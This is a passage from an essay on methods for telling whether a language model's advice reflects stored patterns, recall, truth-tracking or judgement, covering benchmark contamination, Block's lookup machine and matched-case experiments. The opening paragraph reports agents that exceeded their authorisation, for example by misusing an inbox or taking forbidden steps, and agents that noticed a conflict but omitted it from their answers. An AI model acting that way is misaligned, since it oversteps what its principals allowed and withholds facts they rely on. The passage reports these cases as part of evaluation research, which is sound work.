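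In 2026, developers reported that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. Tests of advice can't detect this because they only ask a model what somebody should do. The model can do well by writing what a good adviser would write, and it has no chance to misuse an inbox or take a forbidden step to finish a task. Ratings of moral advice and Piran's test have the same limitation. Nobody carries out the recommendations in Piran's test, so Piran limits its conclusions to advice.

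Sun and colleagues come closer to testing conduct, since they recorded every step their agents took. Even in a fairly harmless search task, some agents recognised a conflict while working but left it out of the answer. But the tasks didn't tempt agents to exceed their instructions. Johnson and colleagues accept that no benchmark can replace "interacting with the real world", and recommend expanding the role of AI systems only slowly.

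People earn a reputation for wisdom through years of conduct in situations that nobody designed as a test. An AI agent working in thousands of homes could build up a long record within weeks. But its developer may replace the model soon afterwards, and the new version could behave differently.

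## What experiments would tell these possibilities apart?

Even a long record of good advice doesn't show how an AI system produced it. Two systems could give the same replies, one by weighing reasons and the other by copying what somebody else had worked out. The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of this possibility in 1981.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block considers what he thinks is the best version of the idea behind the test, that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

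People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, a machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

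Block compares the machine to a man with no skill at chess who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a stored list of conversations. *Understanding AI* (2024) cites McDermott's argument that the number of possible conversations grows so fast that the machine is at best a logical possibility. If the interrogator could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would need at least 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than a model with a trillion (10¹²) weights could store. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer to 13 × 12. A model that can answer new questions therefore can't be looking up whole conversations.

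Block's conclusion that sensible replies can't guarantee intelligence only requires his machine to be possible in principle. Looking up answers on a smaller scale is quite practical, because a model only has to store answers to the questions testers ask.

### Tests that a model has already seen

Test questions get into training data in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists copied test files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, practice datasets that resemble the test, and developers who include the questions on purpose.

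*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models recite tests. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same tests and their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the official solutions. One solution included the original misspelling "examble".

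When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE fell from first to last among four models, and its average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This correction may lower a score too much, since a model can memorise a question that it could also have solved, or too little, since it misses any leaked question that the model didn't write out in full.

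Test questions can also leak into training data in reworded form. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for problems equivalent to test questions but worded differently. They found at least one for every problem in the programming test MBPP, and no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed equivalents. They then trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in the reasoning test MuSR. When these made up about four in every 10,000 training items, a realistic rate, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points.

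In a run with more of these items, scores on a related test stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned MuSR's style of question more than a general skill. But the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was already scoring little better than chance on the related test.

It is hard to be sure that a test's questions were not in a model's training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting this overlap reliable in every setting. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of ability, though it may still reflect ability.

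### An explanation that fits every result

Reynolds explains the benefit of a tool by the errors it lets a system correct. The simpler rival explanation is that tools just make more information available. But if "available" information means whatever a chatbot managed to use, no result could disprove this explanation, because any improvement would show that more information was available and any failure would show that it wasn't.

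Reynolds calls this loose notion "effective coverage" and points out that someone can define it to fit any set of results. A stricter notion, "input coverage", means the relevant content that reaches a system. Testers can list this content before they see any answers.

"Pattern" can likewise be defined too broadly. If it covers any regularity in how a network computes its answers, no result could show that a model does more than follow patterns. The claim that models only reproduce patterns is testable only if "pattern" means a regularity in text.

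### What each description predicts

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) contrasts how recall and reasoning should respond to changes in a question. A model that recalls a stored answer should keep giving it after a small edit changes the question's meaning, but may fail if the question is reworded. A model that reasons should adjust its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does.

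The same approach can tell apart the descriptions of what a chatbot does. Suppose a driver asks whether the Mill Road bridge is open and whether to take it, and the chatbot answers, "It's open, and it's your quickest way."

| What produces the answer | Someone rewords the question | The bridge closes, but the question stays the same | The driver mentions a hospital appointment | A closure notice contradicts the earlier answer |
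|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | May change, especially if the wording is unusual | Stays "open" | Changes if such words usually go with different advice | Follows whatever usually comes next, so an angry user may have the same effect as a notice |
| Relational knowledge | Stays the same | Stays "open" unless the prompt mentions the closure | Adds what follows, such as "a queue could make you late", but doesn't choose | Works out what a closure would imply for the route |
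| Truth-tracking | Stays the same | Changes to "closed" if a working feed reports it | Still says the bridge is open | Changes for a reliable notice but not for mere insistence |
| Judgement | Stays the same | Changes the advice once news of the closure arrives | Changes the advice if the risk of being late outweighs the other reasons | Drops the advice that relied on the bridge and keeps the rest |

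A system can fit more than one row. For example, good advice about a real journey requires relational knowledge, current facts and judgement. A system may also fit one row when asked about roads and another when asked about medicine.

Testers also need to include changes that shouldn't affect the advice. A chatbot that altered its advice after every new sentence would pass the hospital test, but it would also change a driver's route if the driver mentioned the colour of the car.

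Real results often don't fit any one possibility exactly. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects with invented ones, then asked nine models the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, every model scored lower on the invented version, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. If the models had been reciting the real answers, those answers should have appeared often among their mistakes on the invented version, but they made up only 1% to 3% of them. Familiar facts evidently helped the models to reason, but the models were not just recalling the answers.

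*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found much more recitation than Tighidet and colleagues did. It tested eleven leading models of the time on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were almost perfect on the originals, but they often answered an altered puzzle with the famous solution, which no longer fitted. A likely reason for the difference between the studies is that the web is full of solutions to famous puzzles, whereas Tighidet and colleagues wrote new questions.

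People also fall back on familiar answers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that many of the failures critics cite against models closely resemble human ones. Testers therefore need to give people the same altered questions. *PHANTOM RECALL* did this, and the people did better than the models.

### A worked example from a hospital

According to the table, an answer should track the truth only if the relevant facts can reach the system. Reynolds proposes testing this with two kinds of medical question. A record question, such as which drug the hospital recommends first for an infection, can be answered from a guideline or institutional record. A patient question, such as whether this patient's potassium is too high tonight, needs a current observation. The same model would answer both kinds on its own, with a record search, and with a measuring tool.

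Suppose that, out of 100 questions of each kind, the model alone gets 60 record questions and 30 patient questions right. Here are two possible sets of gains, with invented numbers:

| Added to the model | Extra record questions right | Extra patient questions right |
|---|---|---|
| **Result A:** record search | 25 | 3 |
| **Result A:** measuring tool | 1 | 45 |
| **Result B:** record search | 20 | 20 |
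| **Result B:** measuring tool | 20 | 20 |

Result A supports Reynolds's account. The gain from searching records is 22 larger on record questions than on patient questions, and the gain from the measuring tool is 44 larger on patient questions than on record questions. In Result B both differences are zero, which counts against the account. Perhaps the gains in Result B occur because any extra text in the prompt makes the model answer more carefully. The total gain is larger in Result B (80 against 74), so someone who looked only at overall accuracy would prefer Result B.

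The researchers have to sort the questions before they see any answers. If a nurse has already entered tonight's potassium reading in the patient's record, a search can answer the patient question too. The researchers also have to confirm that the search ran and that the model received its results. Otherwise, a lack of improvement might only mean that the software failed.

Result A still wouldn't show that Reynolds's account is better than the simpler input coverage account, because records and measurements are different kinds of information. Reynolds therefore proposes a second experiment with two checkers that have the same information, accuracy and rules for revising answers. One comes from the same family of models as the system it checks, and the other was trained separately. If the input coverage account is right, they will be equally useful. Reynolds predicts that the checker that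 shares fewer of the system's errors will correct more of them.

A richer measure, which counts only the information from a checker that the system didn't already have, makes the same prediction as Reynolds. Researchers would have to compare the two on new combinations of tools and tasks. They also need evidence about how the parts of the system connect, because behaviour alone can't show which process made the information usable.

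### Other methods and their limits

Opening Block's machine would reveal its list of conversations and show how it works. A neural network has no such list, so the closest method is to alter an internal state and watch the output, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's internal board. But they knew what a board looks like and could work out the exact position from the moves. Nobody has a comparable description of how a network would represent "a reason to avoid the bridge", and outsiders can't alter the internal states of most commercial models.

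Testers can run matched cases without access to the network. They write two prompts that differ in one reason and compare the advice. For example, suppose a chatbot tells 100 drivers to take the bridge, and the advice changes for 60 of them when each adds "my passenger is due at the hospital in half an hour". The testers then try "my passenger works at the hospital and has the day off", which mentions the hospital but gives no reason to hurry. If this changes the advice for 55 drivers, the chatbot is mostly responding to the word "hospital". If it changes the advice for only three, the case for judgement is much stronger. AuthorityBench used the same method when it added citations to claims without changing the claims. Matched cases show only that a reason made a difference, not that the chatbot gave it the right weight.

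Editing only problems that a model has already solved can create a false effect if the model's answers vary at random. *CPU-ARC* (2026), which tests a system that reuses stored reasoning, selects problems this way so that a failure can't just mean the original was too hard. It then changes either the wording or the values of each problem while keeping the other the same. But suppose a model gets every version of a question right 90% of the time. On the questions it got right the first time, its score will fall from 100% to about 90% on the second attempt, even if nobody edits them. Testers should therefore repeat the original questions alongside the edited ones.

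A second model can check answers, but it often makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on questions from a large collection of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two people who worked separately.

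Automatic checkers are more independent, but they cover less. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program checked a model's steps as the model wrote them and sent the model back when it found an error. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 62.4% to 68%, and the improvement came in answers where the program had found errors. The program couldn't detect errors in ordinary prose, where most mistakes in advice would occur.

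Questions nobody can answer yet, such as forecasts and open conjectures, are the best protection against leaked answers. A correct answer shows that the model didn't copy it, but not how the model reached it. The protection also doesn't last long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that copies of new benchmarks spread quickly across websites. This method also can't test a model's judgement on questions such as whether someone should have broken a promise, because no future event will reveal the answer.

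### Disputes that no experiment settles

Block and his critics know exactly what his machine does and how, because he made it up, but they still disagree. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. No further test of the machine could settle the disagreement, because it is about what intelligence depends on.

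Block replied to the charge that he was merely redefining "intelligent" by arguing that a good performance can mislead us even under the word's ordinary meaning, as it does with the man who copies the grandmasters' moves. His argument is reasonable, but it is about a concept and makes no prediction.

Block also accepted that his machine might know nothing about recent events. He said the same could be true of an intelligent castaway, and that the programmers could make the machine imitate one. Neither the machine nor the castaway could answer a question about tonight's bridge closure, so a test of truth-tracking can't also serve as a test of intelligence.

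Experiments alone can't settle some disputes about judgement either. A chatbot could match every prediction in the judgement row, and Smith could still deny that it judges, on the grounds that it has nothing at stake. A follower of Brandom could deny it on the grounds that nobody can hold the chatbot responsible for what it says. Experiments can establish whether a chatbot has anything at stake only after people agree on what would count as a stake.

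### What each side should agree to beforehand

A sceptic and a defender can still agree in advance on which results would change their minds. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim, for example, that even larger models won't track truth or causes, which is definite enough to start from. They also accept that outside mechanisms can constrain a model's output, so any agreement has to specify whether it covers the model alone or the model with its tools.

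The two sides could write 500 matched cases after the model's training has ended, and give them to both the model and people. The sceptic could agree to stop saying that the model responds only to surface cues if relevant reasons change its advice about as reliably as people's, and irrelevant words change it no more often than people's. The defender could agree to stop crediting the model with judgement on such questions if irrelevant words change its advice nearly as often as relevant reasons do. Most results will probably lie in between, and both sides should say beforehand that those would leave the question open.

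They should also fix the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the marking method. Otherwise, a defender can blame a failure on the prompt, and a sceptic can dismiss a success by saying the questions must have leaked.

A sceptic who thinks that only a being with something at stake can judge should say so at the start. No test score would change that sceptic's mind, so a low score can't count as support either. Similarly, a defender who thinks that judgement consists only of giving good replies can't treat findings about the network's internal workings as extra evidence that the model judges.

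Researchers don't always keep to their plans. *EnvOS* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, lists each rule its researchers registered in advance, what their code did, and any later correction. Both sides can use such a list to check whether an unexpected result came from the model or from a change in the rules.
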